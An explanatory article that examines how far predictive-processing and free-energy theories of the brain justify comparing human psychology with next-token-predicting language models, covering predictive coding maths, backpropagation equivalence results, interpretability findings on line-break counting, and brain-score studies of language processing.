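# How far predictive-processing theories of the brain support analogies between people and language models

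## What are predictive processing and next-token prediction?

Predictive processing is a family of theories in neuroscience and philosophy on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to perceive, learn and act. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also learn through prediction. During training, a model receives a stretch of text and has to give a high probability to whatever comes next. Some writers argue that because brains and models both predict, what we know about human minds (how people come by their goals, how well they know themselves, what they value) applies to models too.

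*Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (Rao, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) calls the training objective of language models "a form of predictive coding". Its lead author, Rajesh Rao, helped to build the best-known predictive model of the visual cortex. But the paper also argues that language models lack several features of current brain models, including action. How far prediction supports an analogy between people and language models depends on what "predict" means for a cortex and for a language model.

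### Predictive coding

The idea that perception involves inference goes back at least to Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century German physicist and physiologist. Many different scenes could produce the same image on the eye, so the light that reaches it is never enough to determine what is there. *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function* (Jiang and Rao, 2021) illustrates this with a photograph of footprints that look like hollows in the ground, but like bumps when the photograph is turned upside down. The visual system assumes that light comes from above and interprets the shadows accordingly, without the viewer noticing.

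The word "coding" comes from engineering. Early schemes for sending video saved bandwidth by transmitting only the difference between each frame and the one before it, which amounts to predicting that nothing will change and sending the error. Millidge, Seth and Buckley recount in *Predictive Coding* (2021) that neuroscientists applied this idea to the retina in 1982, suggesting that a retinal cell could save effort by signalling how much the light at one point differs from the level predicted from the light around it. David Mumford extended the idea to the whole cortex in 1992, but without simulations. Rao and Dana Ballard simulated it in 1999 with a small working network.

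Their network has several levels, and the image enters at the bottom. Each level above holds a set of numbers, standing for the firing rates of neurons, that are an estimate of what is causing the activity one level down. The lower levels represent edges, higher ones represent parts of objects, and the highest represent whole objects.

1. Each level sends a prediction down to the level below: the activity that should be there if the current estimate is right.
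2. Separate neurons at the lower level subtract this prediction from the actual activity. The remainder is the prediction error.
3. The errors travel up, and the higher level shifts its estimate in whatever direction shrinks them. It then sends down a new prediction.
4. The loop repeats until the estimates settle. Only then do the synapses, the connections between neurons, change a little, so that similar images will produce smaller errors in future.

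In symbols, the bottom of the hierarchy assumes that an image I arises as

I = f(U r) + n

where r is the list of firing rates, U is a table of connection strengths, f is a simple function and n is random noise. Each column of U is a pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, and r gives the amount of each pattern in the present image. If f leaves its input unchanged, and if we drop the terms that keep r and U from growing too large, Jiang and Rao's two update rules become

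change in r = k₁ × [ Uᵀ(I − U r) / σ² + (r_td − r) / σ_td² ]

change in U = k₂ × (I − U r) rᵀ / σ²

Here I − U r is the error at the image, and r_td is the next level's prediction of r, so r_td − r is the error one level up. The superscript T means that a table or list has its rows and columns swapped, and σ² and σ_td² are the variances of the noise at the two levels. The constant k₁ sets how fast activity changes, and k₂, which is much smaller, sets how fast synapses change. Both rules reduce the same total of squared errors, but firing rates change while one image is being viewed, whereas synapses change over thousands of images.

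The synapses store a generative model, a learned model of how observations arise, which a system can use to predict or produce observations. Perception runs that model in reverse, from the observation back to its probable cause. The learning rule for each synapse uses only the activity on either side of it, so learning needs no signal from a distant output. If every prediction starts at zero, the first step of the loop is the same kind of upward pass that a standard image-recognition network performs once before it stops. The predictive coding network then goes on to correct the result.

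Rao and Ballard's simulation attracted attention because it explained an odd finding. Some neurons in the visual cortex respond to a short bar but stop responding when the bar extends beyond the patch of the visual field they cover. A simple bar detector should not be affected by anything outside its patch. In the simulation, these neurons carry prediction errors. Bars in natural images usually continue, so the higher level predicts a long bar well and little error remains. It predicts a short bar poorly, so the error neurons fire. The section on word prediction discusses later experimental evidence for and against the theory.

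### Precision

The variances in those equations determine how much weight each error gets. An error from a noisy signal should move the estimate less than an error from a reliable one. Theorists call this weight the signal's precision, which is the inverse of its variance.

Suppose someone expects a room to be at 20 degrees, with a precision of 1, and their senses indicate 26 degrees, with a precision of 2. *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning* (Bogacz, 2017) derives a rule for updating the estimate. One term pulls the estimate towards the expectation and the other pulls it towards the evidence, each with a strength equal to its distance from the estimate multiplied by its precision. The estimate starts at 20, where the expectation exerts no pull and the evidence pulls upwards with a strength of 2 × 6 = 12. At 22, the upward pull is 2 × 4 = 8 and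 the downward pull is 1 × 2 = 2. At 24, both pulls are 4, so the estimate stops changing. This is the average of the two temperatures weighted by precision: (1 × 20 + 2 × 26) / 3 = 24. If the precisions were swapped, the estimate would settle at 22.

Averages of this sort work only when the cause and the signal are on the same scale. In Bogacz's example, a simple animal judges the size of a piece of food from the light it reflects, and the light's intensity grows with the square of the size. The animal expects a size of 3, which would give an intensity of 9 on average, but it registers an intensity of 2. With both precisions equal to 1, the estimate settles at about 1.6, far below the expected size and close to the 1.4 implied by the light alone. The generative model, here the squaring rule, determines how far an error at the eye shifts the estimate of the food's size.

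A brain would also have to learn precisions. In Bogacz's version, it does this by tracking the usual size of the squared errors and storing the result in connection strengths. The same mechanism could also explain attention. On this account, attending to a feature means raising the precision of the errors about it.

### Four terms that writers run together

Writers often use "predictive coding", "predictive processing", "the free energy principle" and "active inference" as near-synonyms. *Predictive coding I* (2024), an introduction in the journal *Philosophy Compass*, begins by noting that "predictive processing" and "free energy minimisation" are sometimes other names for predictive coding. Distinguishing the four ideas is useful because evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

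Predictive coding is the proposal described above, that predictions go down a hierarchy and errors go up. It is specific enough that recordings from neurons could provide evidence against it. *An Introduction to Predictive Processing Models of Perception and Decision‐Making* describes predictive processing as a broad set of ideas about how the brain may use predictive models, and names predictive coding and active inference as its two most influential theories. In active inference, an animal can reduce a prediction error either by changing its estimate or by acting on the world until the input fits the prediction. The theory also treats a goal as a kind of prediction about what the animal will observe.

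The free energy principle is a different sort of claim. It comes from Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, and it concerns far more than brains. According to the principle, one can describe any system that persists as a distinct thing as minimising a quantity called variational free energy. Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues (2025), in *Five Fristonian Formulae*, apply it to the parts of cells, to whole organisms and to societies. In the notation of Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, lightly rearranged, the quantity is

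F = Σ Q(h) × log [ Q(h) / ( P(d | h) × P(h) ) ]

Here d is the data the system receives, and h is a possible hidden cause of the data. P(h) is the probability of h before the data arrive, and P(d | h) is the probability of the data if h is the cause. Together they make up the generative model. Q(h) is the probability the system currently gives to h. The sign Σ means the sum of the expression over every possible h.

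For example, a shape in a dim hallway is equally likely to be a cat or a bag. A cat would move with probability 0.8, and a bag, in a draught, with probability 0.2, so the overall probability of movement is 0.5. The surprisal of movement is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is 1 bit in base 2. If the observer sees the shape move but stays at fifty-fifty, the free energy F is about 1.32 bits. If the observer updates to the probability that probability theory gives, 0.8 for the cat, F falls to exactly 1 bit. No belief brings F below the surprisal, which is why theorists describe free energy as an upper bound on surprise. Lundh (2026) cautions in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* that surprise in this sense measures how improbable an outcome is under a model and should not be confused with the feeling, which people often enjoy.

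Prediction error, the difference between a received signal and a predicted one, enters the formula only under further assumptions. If the noise in the signals follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), Jiang and Rao show that F becomes the sum of two parts: the squared prediction error, weighted by precision, and a penalty for beliefs that stray far from the prior. Predictive coding requires more assumptions. Gershman lists a hierarchical generative model, beliefs that treat the hidden causes as Gaussian and independent of one another, a simplified version of the free energy near its most probable value, and a procedure that reduces it step by step along its slope. If one of these changes, the principle can still hold even though predictive coding fails.

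*Vanilla PP for Philosophers*, a primer, describes predictive processing as fundamentally "just a way of minimizing free energy". Even if that is right, Rao and Ballard's network predates the free energy principle and works whether or not Friston is right about cells and societies, and the principle would survive the network's failure. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that the principle, as a piece of mathematics, is not falsifiable, and they compare it to the principle of least action in physics. On their account, experiments could refute a theory based on the principle only once someone commits to a particular generative model for a particular system. Gershman worries that when such a theory fails, it is hard to know which of its many assumptions is wrong.

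### Next-token prediction

Language models are trained on next-token prediction. Software cuts text into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed list, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token on the list. The task is to give a high probability to the token that actually comes next.

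Take the words "She put the kettle on the". A model might give "stove" a probability of 0.5 and "hob" a probability of 0.25, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The text then continues, and the model incurs a cost equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual token. If the next word is "stove", the cost is 1 bit. If it is "hob", the cost is 2 bits. A token with a probability of one in a thousand would have cost about 10. The average of these costs over a whole text is the cross-entropy loss:

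L = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where N is the number of tokens, xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability that the model gave it in view of all the tokens before it. (Developers usually use natural logarithms, which changes the unit and nothing else.) The cost of a single token is its surprisal, the same measure as in the hallway, with text in place of sensory data.

This loss is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies of the next token. Suppose "stove" and "hob" each follow a certain context half the time. A model that gives each a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 1 bit. A model that gives "stove" 0.9 and "hob" 0.1 has a loss of 0.15 bits when the next word is "stove" and 3.3 bits when it is "hob", which averages 1.7. In varied text, the real frequencies depend on grammar, facts, the writer's style and what the writer was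 trying to do.

Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer. According to Rao and colleagues, a brain has to carry earlier input forward in its own changing activity, while a transformer keeps a long window of earlier tokens available and computes which of them bear on the next one. Engineers call this mechanism attention, after the idea in human psychology that inspired it. During training, the software measures the loss at the output, uses a method called backpropagation to work out how a slight change in each of the model's internal numbers, its weights, would alter the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, repeats this over trillions of tokens of text.

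The result is a base model, which continues text. If a person types in a question, the model may produce an answer or more questions like it, since lists of questions are also common on the internet. To produce a passage, software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The weights normally stay fixed during this process.

Chat assistants also go through post-training. Developers usually begin by fine-tuning the model to predict the assistant's answers in a collection of good example conversations. This uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, but on different text. Reinforcement learning changes the objective. The model writes a complete answer, the answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. In one version, the score comes from a second model trained to imitate people's judgements about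 which of two answers is better. In another, used heavily for mathematics and programming, the score depends on whether the final answer is correct or the program passes its tests.

After reinforcement learning, a model still outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the software still picks one at a time. In a base model, these probabilities estimate how a text of this kind would continue. Reinforcement learning shifts them towards whatever scores well, even if people rarely write it. Rao and colleagues count this as a defect, because the model no longer matches the distribution of its training data and has moved away from the aim of learning a generative model of that data.

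## In what respects are brains and language models both predictors?

Brains and language models both predict, on at least some definitions of the word. Drawing conclusions about a model's psychology from this similarity is an argument from analogy, which infers from one property that two things share that they also share another. The argument works only if the shared property is relevant to the inferred one and no known difference between the two things undermines the inference. Toxicologists test drugs on rats, for example, because rats and people break down many chemicals in similar ways. If a drug damages a rat's liver, that is a reason to think it could damage a human liver, since the shared chemistry may be what causes the damage. But rats cannot vomit, so a drug that never makes a rat vomit may still make a person vomit.

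Even if people often misreport the reasons for their choices, the fact that models are also predictors suggests that models do the same only if prediction is part of why people misreport. If people misreport because the processes that produce explanations have little access to the processes that made the choice, then we should look for that lack of access in models. A model might well have it, but the fact that it predicts would be no reason to think so.

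### Alexander's argument about levels

When comparing brains with language models, it is easy to confuse four levels of description: the process that designed the system, the objective it learns under, the computation it ends up performing, and its behaviour.

The blogger Scott Alexander uses levels of this kind to argue against the claim that a language model is "just a next-token predictor" in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026). He was joining a debate that the journalist Kelsey Piper had started. In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument), Piper points out that chatbots also get further training to follow instructions. Some commenters replied that this training only adds a layer to a machine that still predicts tokens.

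Alexander argues that people are predictors on the same levels as models are. Evolution designed the brain by selecting for survival and reproduction, and AI companies design models for profit. A genome cannot contain things that differ between people and cultures, such as a mother's face or the vocabulary of a language. It could in theory contain other facts, such as which animals are most nutritious, but it is too small for many of them to be worth including. So evolution produced brains that learn, which Alexander says they do largely by predicting what their senses will deliver. Companies could not write down everything a model should know either, so they gave it an algorithm that learns by predicting tokens. In both cases, learning produces a model of the world and a set of procedures. A child learns to add partly because addition predicts what a teacher will say after "three plus three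 is". An adult doing a sum just carries the one, without thinking about reproduction or about predicting a teacher.

Alexander argues that it is a mistake to treat how a system came to be as a description of what it is doing now. Training rewarded models for prediction, and evolution rewarded people for reproduction. If that kind of history meant that a model could not really be doing arithmetic, then people could not really be doing it either. Similarly, a monk can take a vow of celibacy even though evolution shaped his brain for having children.

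This argument answers the dismissal even if predictive processing is false, since the comparison with evolution is enough to show that an objective does not describe the mechanism that achieves it. But for the same reason, two systems with similar objectives could perform very different computations, so the fact that brains and language models both learn by predicting is no positive reason to expect a human-like psychology in the models. Alexander allows for differences and attributes them to the "specific prediction tasks" on which each system learned. He also writes that people and AIs both do "good, normal thinking" at the level of procedures and world models. That may be right, but it does not follow from the objective, so it needs evidence from inside the models.

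The objectives are also less alike than Alexander's phrase "next-sense-datum" suggests. In Rao and Ballard's original network, the higher levels predict present activity, not future activity. Later versions do forecast. In one, which Rao and colleagues call dynamic predictive coding, higher levels of the cortex represent longer stretches of time. If the theory is right, the cortex also has errors at every level, whereas a language model in pretraining has a single loss at its output. People also learn from rewards throughout their lives. Gros (2025), in *From generative AI to the brain*, suggests that the brain may build its world model and fine-tune it through reinforcement at the same time, whereas developers usually run the two as separate stages. Alexander calls the analogy very close but not exact, which seems fair for the newer models of the cortex but seems to overstate the similarity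 for the older ones.

### How a model predicts a line break

Alexander's main example comes from research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. This is literally next-token prediction, because a line break is a token like any other. The model receives only a sequence of tokens of different lengths, not an image of the page. To place the break correctly, it has to work out how many characters the current line already contains, how many fit on a line, and whether the next word is too long for the remaining space.

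The model represents the possible character counts along a curve that winds through a space of about six dimensions. Alexander explains that the model could not handle a single number that grows along the line finely enough. Using a separate dimension for each possible count would take about a hundred dimensions for one small job. Parts of the attention mechanism "twist" the curve to estimate how far away the edge of the line is. Later steps arrange the estimates so that a simple boundary separates the cases that need a line break from those that don't. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed this account by intervening on the model's internal activity. They also found sequences of characters that disrupt the count, which they call visual illusions.

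So a plain prediction objective can produce a counting procedure rather than a lookup of which token usually follows the last one. The objective alone does not guarantee this, however. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, researchers trained a small transformer to predict line breaks in synthetic text. Early in training, deleting the part of its activity that would later hold the character count made no difference. Then the curve representing the count formed fairly suddenly, just as the model began to place breaks accurately, although the objective had not changed. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* compares publicly available models on the same task and concludes that size alone does not determine how well a model performs.

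Gurnee and colleagues compare the features that represent the character count to place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that each respond when an animal is in a particular location. Alexander found a similar comparison in work on entorhinal cells, which also help to track location and whose joint activity lies on a doughnut-shaped surface. These parallels may reflect a good general way for a network to keep track of a position. But neuroscientists first found place cells in rats, so the parallel is as much a reason to expect a rat's psychology as a person's. A person copying out a page by hand sees the margin approaching and does not count characters. The person and the model can therefore make the same correct prediction through different mechanisms, since the model has only tokens and cannot see the page.

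### Do the two systems learn from errors in the same way?

A language model learns through backpropagation, which carries the error at the output back through every layer. *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) gives two reasons why neuroscientists doubt that brains can do this. First, the right change to a connection depends on everything between it and the output, but a synapse seems to have access only to nearby activity. Second, backpropagation needs the path that carries errors back to have the same weights as the path that carried the signal forward.

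Predictive coding does not need distant information, because each layer has its own errors. The standard version still needs matching weights in both directions, though there are proposals for how these might develop. If predictive coding produced the same weight changes as backpropagation, one apparent difference between brains and models would matter much less. To compare the two methods, researchers usually run predictive coding in the opposite direction from Rao and Ballard, with predictions going from the input towards the answer. They fix the input at one end of the network and the correct answer at the other. In a language model, the correct answer would be the token that came next.

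A tiny network shows where the methods agree and differ. It has an input of 1, one hidden neuron and one output neuron. Weight w₁ connects the input to the hidden neuron, and weight w₂ connects the hidden neuron to the output. Both weights are 1, so the network outputs 1, but the correct answer is 2.

Backpropagation leaves the hidden neuron's activity at 1 and passes the output error of 1 back through w₂. Each weight should then rise in proportion to the error after it times the activity before it, and this product is 1 for both weights. Predictive coding holds the output at 2 and lets the hidden neuron's activity, v, change. The predicted value of v, based on the input, is 1, and the predicted output is v. The sum of squared errors, (v − 1)² + (2 − v)², is smallest when v is 1.5, which leaves an error of 0.5 at both the hidden neuron and the output. The first weight then changes by 0.5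 × 1 = 0.5 and the second by 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75.

| Method | Hidden activity after settling | Change in w₁ | Change in w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Predictive coding | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Predictive coding with frozen predictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The last row uses a modification called the fixed prediction assumption. The hidden neuron's activity still changes, but the network calculates every error against the predictions it made before it received the correct answer. Under this assumption, the two methods agree exactly.

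Millidge and colleagues showed that predictive coding can reproduce the results of backpropagation for essentially any network that backpropagation can train, including the recurrent networks that engineers used for language before transformers. But Rosenbaum (2021) points out in *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation* that the equivalence depends on holding the predictions fixed. Otherwise, the settled activities no longer match the predictions, and the algebra that would turn local errors into backpropagation's gradients no longer works. If the activities did match the predictions, every error would be zero and the network would learn nothing.

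Rosenbaum tested both the strict and frozen versions of predictive coding. On images of handwritten digits, a five-layer network learned about as well with the strict version as with backpropagation, although the weight changes differed and training took 31 seconds instead of 8. On a larger network and harder images, the strict version failed, and its loss went up. The frozen version worked on both tasks. But Rosenbaum shows that, with the right step size, the frozen version is "just backpropagation with extra steps", so any brain circuit that could run it could run backpropagation directly. The usual derivation of predictive coding from probability theory also doesn't produce the freezing step.

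*Reverse Differentiation via Predictive Coding* (2021) describes another version of predictive coding that matches backpropagation exactly if every error starts at zero and each layer changes its weights at one particular moment. The review by Millidge and colleagues notes that the first update also matches without frozen predictions. In each case, the weights change before the correct answer can disturb the network's activity much.

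Song, Millidge and colleagues think the disturbance is the useful part (*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, 2024). On their account, the brain first settles into the activity that would have given the right answer, and only then changes its synapses to make that activity more likely. They call this process prospective configuration, which is shown in the middle row of the table.

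In one example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an injured ear. Backpropagation weakens the connections that led the bear to expect the sound, including some that also support the expectation of the smell, so the bear expects the smell less strongly next time. In prospective configuration, the shared neurons become less active before the connections change. This weakens the smell prediction, creating an error, and the network strengthens the connection to smell to compensate.

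Song and colleagues also simulated earlier experiments on people. In one, participants moved a stick towards a target while a force pushed it off course, in one direction when the background was blue and in the other when it was red. Later, some participants felt the "blue" push while the background was red. Their responses on blue trials then changed, even though they had not just seen blue. A small predictive coding network reproduced this change because the push reactivated its representation of the blue context. The same network trained with backpropagation did not reproduce it.

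If people learn like this, a new experience affects their old knowledge differently from how it affects a language model's, which matters for any claim about how either changes its mind. But the evidence comes from small networks fitted to a few experiments, and newer work complicates it. Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz (2026), in *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks*, found that the two methods converge, even without frozen predictions, when a network has many more neurons in each layer than it has layers. They proved this for linear networks with suitably scaled weights.

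We can see why by replacing the tiny network's one hidden neuron with 100, each connected to the output with a weight of 1/100. When the network holds the output at 2, each hidden neuron moves by only about 0.01 instead of 0.5, because many neurons share the correction. The activities therefore stay almost fixed at the original predictions.

Innocenti and colleagues also tested nonlinear networks, including small transformers that learned to predict characters in Shakespeare. The two methods agreed almost perfectly when the networks were wide and their activity had time to settle. A few months earlier, *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) had stated that it was unknown whether predictive coding could train a standard transformer at all. But the new tests ran for only 100 training steps, and activity in the deepest networks took up to 100,000 rounds to settle.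 A transformer's attention also compares tokens across the whole text, which is not a local operation.

Innocenti and colleagues suggest that the brain is much wider than it is deep, citing its thousands of synapses per neuron and six cortical layers. If so, predictive coding in the brain could be close to backpropagation. This is hard to reconcile with the theory of prospective configuration, because the distinctive effects that Song and colleagues report should then be small. But Song and colleagues describe the visual cortex as deep, and a signal does pass through several cortical areas, each with its own layers. Bogacz is an author of both papers, so this is not a dispute between rival camps. Innocenti and colleagues also leave open the possibility that scaling the weights differently would keep predictive coding distinct from backpropagation.

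Even exact agreement would show only that the two methods make the same changes when given the same network and the same data. Brains and language models differ in both. The equivalence removes one objection to the analogy, that models learn in a way no brain could, but it gives no reason to expect a model to have any particular human trait.

### Errors and memory while the system is in use

In predictive coding, prediction errors quickly correct the brain's current estimate and slowly change its synapses. Language models use prediction errors only during training, to adjust their weights slowly. When a chatbot user types an unexpected word, it enters the model as one more token. The software normally does not calculate how improbable the word was, and no error signal travels back through the layers to revise what they computed earlier.

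However, much of this contrast disappears when predictive coding runs from input to answer, as it does in the comparisons with backpropagation. *Predictive Coding-based Deep Neural Network Fine-tuning for Computationally Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2025) notes that if the output is free to take any value, such a network gives the same result as a single forward pass through an ordinary network. Nothing contradicts its predictions, so the errors can all fall to zero. In Rao and Ballard's version, the network predicts the image, which stays fixed while the estimates adjust. The mathematical results that bring predictive coding closest to backpropagation therefore concern a version in which errors do little during perception, although the role of errors in perception is the part of the theory that matters most for claims about how people see and hear.

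Brains may also learn continuously. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* argues that backpropagation is implausible in a brain partly because it has separate phases for inference and learning, and proposes a simulated cortical circuit in which learning is always on. The circuit's error feedback can be made weak, which gives learning like backpropagation, or strong, which moves the circuit's activity towards a target, as in the theory of Song and colleagues.

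A large "prediction error" at some point in a network does not always mean that the input there was surprising. Rosenbaum calculated the errors in a large image-recognition network that had correctly labelled a picture of a triceratops. They were largest on the triceratops, the most predictable thing in a picture with that label. When Rosenbaum gave the network a false label for another picture, the errors grew much larger overall, as one would expect. Rosenbaum looked at only a few pictures, but anyone who matches a model's surprisal to an error signal in the brain still needs to show that the two measure the same thing.

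Memory differs too, because a transformer can look back at earlier tokens in its context window, while a brain has to carry earlier input forward. A person who has read fifty pages of a novel usually remembers the plot and very few exact sentences, but a model with those pages in its window can often quote from any of them. Gros links the context window to working memory. Both hold information for current use, but their limits are so different that applying findings about what people forget to models requires a separate argument. The difference is smaller when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because each step becomes part of the text it reads next, and the model carries its intermediate results forward in its own words.

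In-context learning is perhaps the closest thing in a language model to the brain's fast correction of its estimates. If a prompt contains several English words, each followed by an invented translation that reverses its letters, a model may reverse the next word too. The examples change the activity inside the model, and therefore the probabilities of the next token, without changing any weights. This is a bit like how a listener adjusts to a strange accent within a few sentences.

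In-context learning is only a partial counterpart to the brain's fast correction. According to the theory, the brain makes this correction by comparing predictions with input, and a transformer has no built-in part that does this. Training could produce one, since later layers can use both the earlier tokens and what the model computed from them, but researchers would have to find it, as Gurnee and colleagues found the counting mechanism. In-context learning also ends with the context. In a brain, the errors that correct an estimate also cause lasting changes in the synapses, so a listener who adjusts to an accent may understand it better the following week.

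### The generality problem

The free energy principle is abstract enough to describe both systems despite these differences, so a defender of the analogy could appeal to it. Its terms fit a model in training fairly well, because pretraining lowers the model's average surprisal and free energy is an upper bound on surprisal. But if everything that persists minimises free energy, then people and language models share this property with bacteria, and sharing it is no reason to think that models misreport the reasons for their choices as people do.

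The same problem arises without the free energy principle. Some file-compression programs estimate the probability of each next symbol and give the shortest codes to the most probable ones. Old phone keyboards could suggest words using a table of which word tends to follow which. Cross-entropy loss applies to both exactly as it applies to a language model, so both are next-token predictors in the full sense, even though there is almost nothing psychological to say about them.

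"Reduces prediction error" is true of both brains and language models, but very little about human psychology follows from it. A more specific description, such as predictive coding, has testable consequences for perception and attention, but it no longer fits both systems, because a standard transformer has no built-in downward predictions, upward errors or precision weights.

A system that predicts a complicated source very well probably has to capture some of the structure of that source. Representing facts about tigers helps to predict a tiger's next move, and counting helps to predict line breaks. Successful prediction is therefore strong evidence that a system has captured such structure, and this is the best part of the positive case for models. But the structure belongs to whatever the system predicts, which for a language model is mostly text that people wrote.

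### Shared computation or human-written text?

Chatbots often seem human because they apologise, make jokes and give reasons for their opinions. One explanation is that they have learned by predicting, as brains do, and have arrived at similar computations. Another is that they have learned to predict what people write, which is full of apologies, jokes and reasons. A model can better predict an angry letter, for example, if it has learned what angry people exaggerate and leave out. Post-training then teaches the model from more human writing and judgements. This second explanation doesn't require a transformer to have anything in common with a cortex.

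We can separate the explanations by keeping the objective and changing the data. Biologists have trained models on DNA with the same next-token loss, so that the model assigns a probability to each of the four letters of the genetic code given the letters before it. Forecasters have trained neural networks on decades of weather records to predict the atmosphere several hours ahead. These systems learn through backpropagation, and some have much the same architecture as a language model. If predicting were enough to produce a human-like psychology, they should show signs of one, but there is no reason to think that a weather model overrates its abilities or resents criticism.

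One could reasonably object that the test is unfair, because a model of DNA has no words and could not apologise even if it had something like regret. For traits that people show mainly through language, the comparison does not prove much by itself. But it does put the burden of proof on anyone who infers those traits from prediction alone, since these predictors show no sign of them.

The test is fairer for effects that do not need words. When evidence is weak, a good predictor favours whatever is common. People do this when they mishear an unusual surname as a familiar one, and a model of DNA should do it when the preceding letters give little information about the next one. Prediction is relevant to this bias, so the bias should appear whatever the data are about. By contrast, if embarrassment appears in a chatbot but not in a weather model, prediction cannot be the whole explanation,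 and the chatbot's training text is the obvious place to look for the rest.

Some language models train on the same kind of text but learn to fill in missing words anywhere in a passage instead of always predicting the next one. They too produce fluent, human-sounding answers, which suggests that strict left-to-right prediction matters less than the text does. But the text alone is not enough, since the phone keyboard's table also came from human writing. A model also needs the capacity to capture what is in the text and a training method that makes it do so.

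The two explanations can both be partly true, and some evidence fits either one. For instance, when a model's activity resembles recordings from the brain of someone listening to a story, the model and the brain are both processing human language, so the resemblance could come from the language. Similarly, a model that expresses human values could have learned them by imitation.

But the two explanations predict different patterns of similarity between models and people. If the similarity comes from the text, models should be most like people in what people write about, such as how it feels to lose an argument or why someone left a job. They should be less like people in what hardly anyone writes down, such as how many milliseconds faster people read a familiar word. If the similarity comes from shared computation, it should be about as strong for the unwritten effects as for the written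 ones.

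## Does the brain predict words the way a language model does?

Neuroscientists have compared many recordings of brain activity with the internal activity of language models, and several have concluded that the brain, like a model, predicts the next word. A model could not have copied this brain activity from its training text, because people don't write down what their temporal lobe does when they hear a word.

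That conclusion could mean that the brain forms expectations of some kind about what it will hear, that it works out which word is coming and prepares for it, or that people learn language by predicting words and correcting their errors, as a model does in pretraining. Each claim is stronger than the one before, and writers often treat evidence for a weaker claim as support for a stronger one.

### Listeners have expectations

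People read a word faster when the context makes it likely. When someone reads "She put the kettle on the violin", electrodes on the scalp pick up a larger negative voltage about 400 milliseconds after "violin" than they would after "stove". Researchers used to measure how expected a word was by asking volunteers to fill in the blank, which is impractical for a whole audiobook. They now usually use a language model to calculate the word's surprisal. *What's Surprising About Surprisal* describes surprisal and similar measures as "unequivocally robust predictors" of brain activity and behaviour.

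The brain is sensitive to how predictable words are, but a response that comes after a word doesn't show that the brain predicted it. Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* that linguists first proposed surprisal as a measure of how hard it is to fit a word into the grammar of a sentence. An unpredictable word may therefore take longer to process even if the brain hadn't guessed which word would come next.

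Some evidence of prediction does come from before the word appears. *Reassessing prediction in the brain* (Azizpour, Westner and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which Wang and colleagues recorded the brain's electrical activity just before a highly predictable noun. The pattern of activity revealed whether the noun would refer to something animate. However, the experiments needed a one-second pause before the noun, which may have encouraged people to guess in a way they normally don't. In conversation, which is more natural, people often start to reply with almost no gap, so they must have anticipated how the other speaker's sentence would end.

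### How to compute a brain score

Language models seemed to offer a way to study prediction in ordinary listening. Researchers record volunteers' brain activity while playing or showing them a text, and give the same text to a model. They then calculate a brain score, which measures how accurately the model's activity predicts the brain's.

1. For each word, they record the activity of one of the model's layers. In GPT-2 Small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, this is a list of 768 numbers.
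2. They use most of the brain recording to fit a linear regression. It gives each of the 768 numbers a weight, so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the activity measured at one place in the brain. A penalty on large weights makes the regression less likely to fit noise.
3. They apply these weights to the rest of the text and compare the predicted activity with the real activity.
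4. They repeat this for every place in the brain, and often for every layer of the model.

Many studies report the correlation between predicted and real activity. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, instead use

R² = 1 − MSE_M / MSE_I

where MSE_M is the average squared error of the regression on the held-out data, and MSE_I is the error from always guessing the average activity in the training data. If always guessing the average gives an error of 1 and the regression reduces it to 0.97, the brain score is 0.03. That is about the level that Feghhi and colleagues found for GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, when people read short passages in a scanner: 0.032 in one experiment and 0.037 in another.

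These scores are low partly because brain recordings are noisy, so researchers often divide them by an estimate of the best score any model could get on such noisy data. As a result, a model can account for all of the "explainable" variation in a recording while leaving most of the raw variation unexplained.

The regression is fitted separately for each model and each place in the brain. A high score means that some weighted mixture of the model's numbers rises and falls with activity there. This can happen even if no single part of the model behaves like a part of the brain.

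### The case for similarity

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) made the most influential comparison in *The neural architecture of language*. They tested 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. In the first, people read short passages during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen, typically measuring it every couple of seconds. In the second, five people read 52 sentences while electrodes on the surface of their brains recorded electrical activity directly, a method called electrocorticography (ECoG). In the third, five people listened to stories during fMRI.

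GPT2-XL had the highest brain score and accounted for 100% of the explainable variation on one dataset. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to have higher brain scores. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that predictive processing "fundamentally shapes" how people understand language. They also found that untrained models with random weights did surprisingly well, and suggested that the models' design contributes substantially to the fit.

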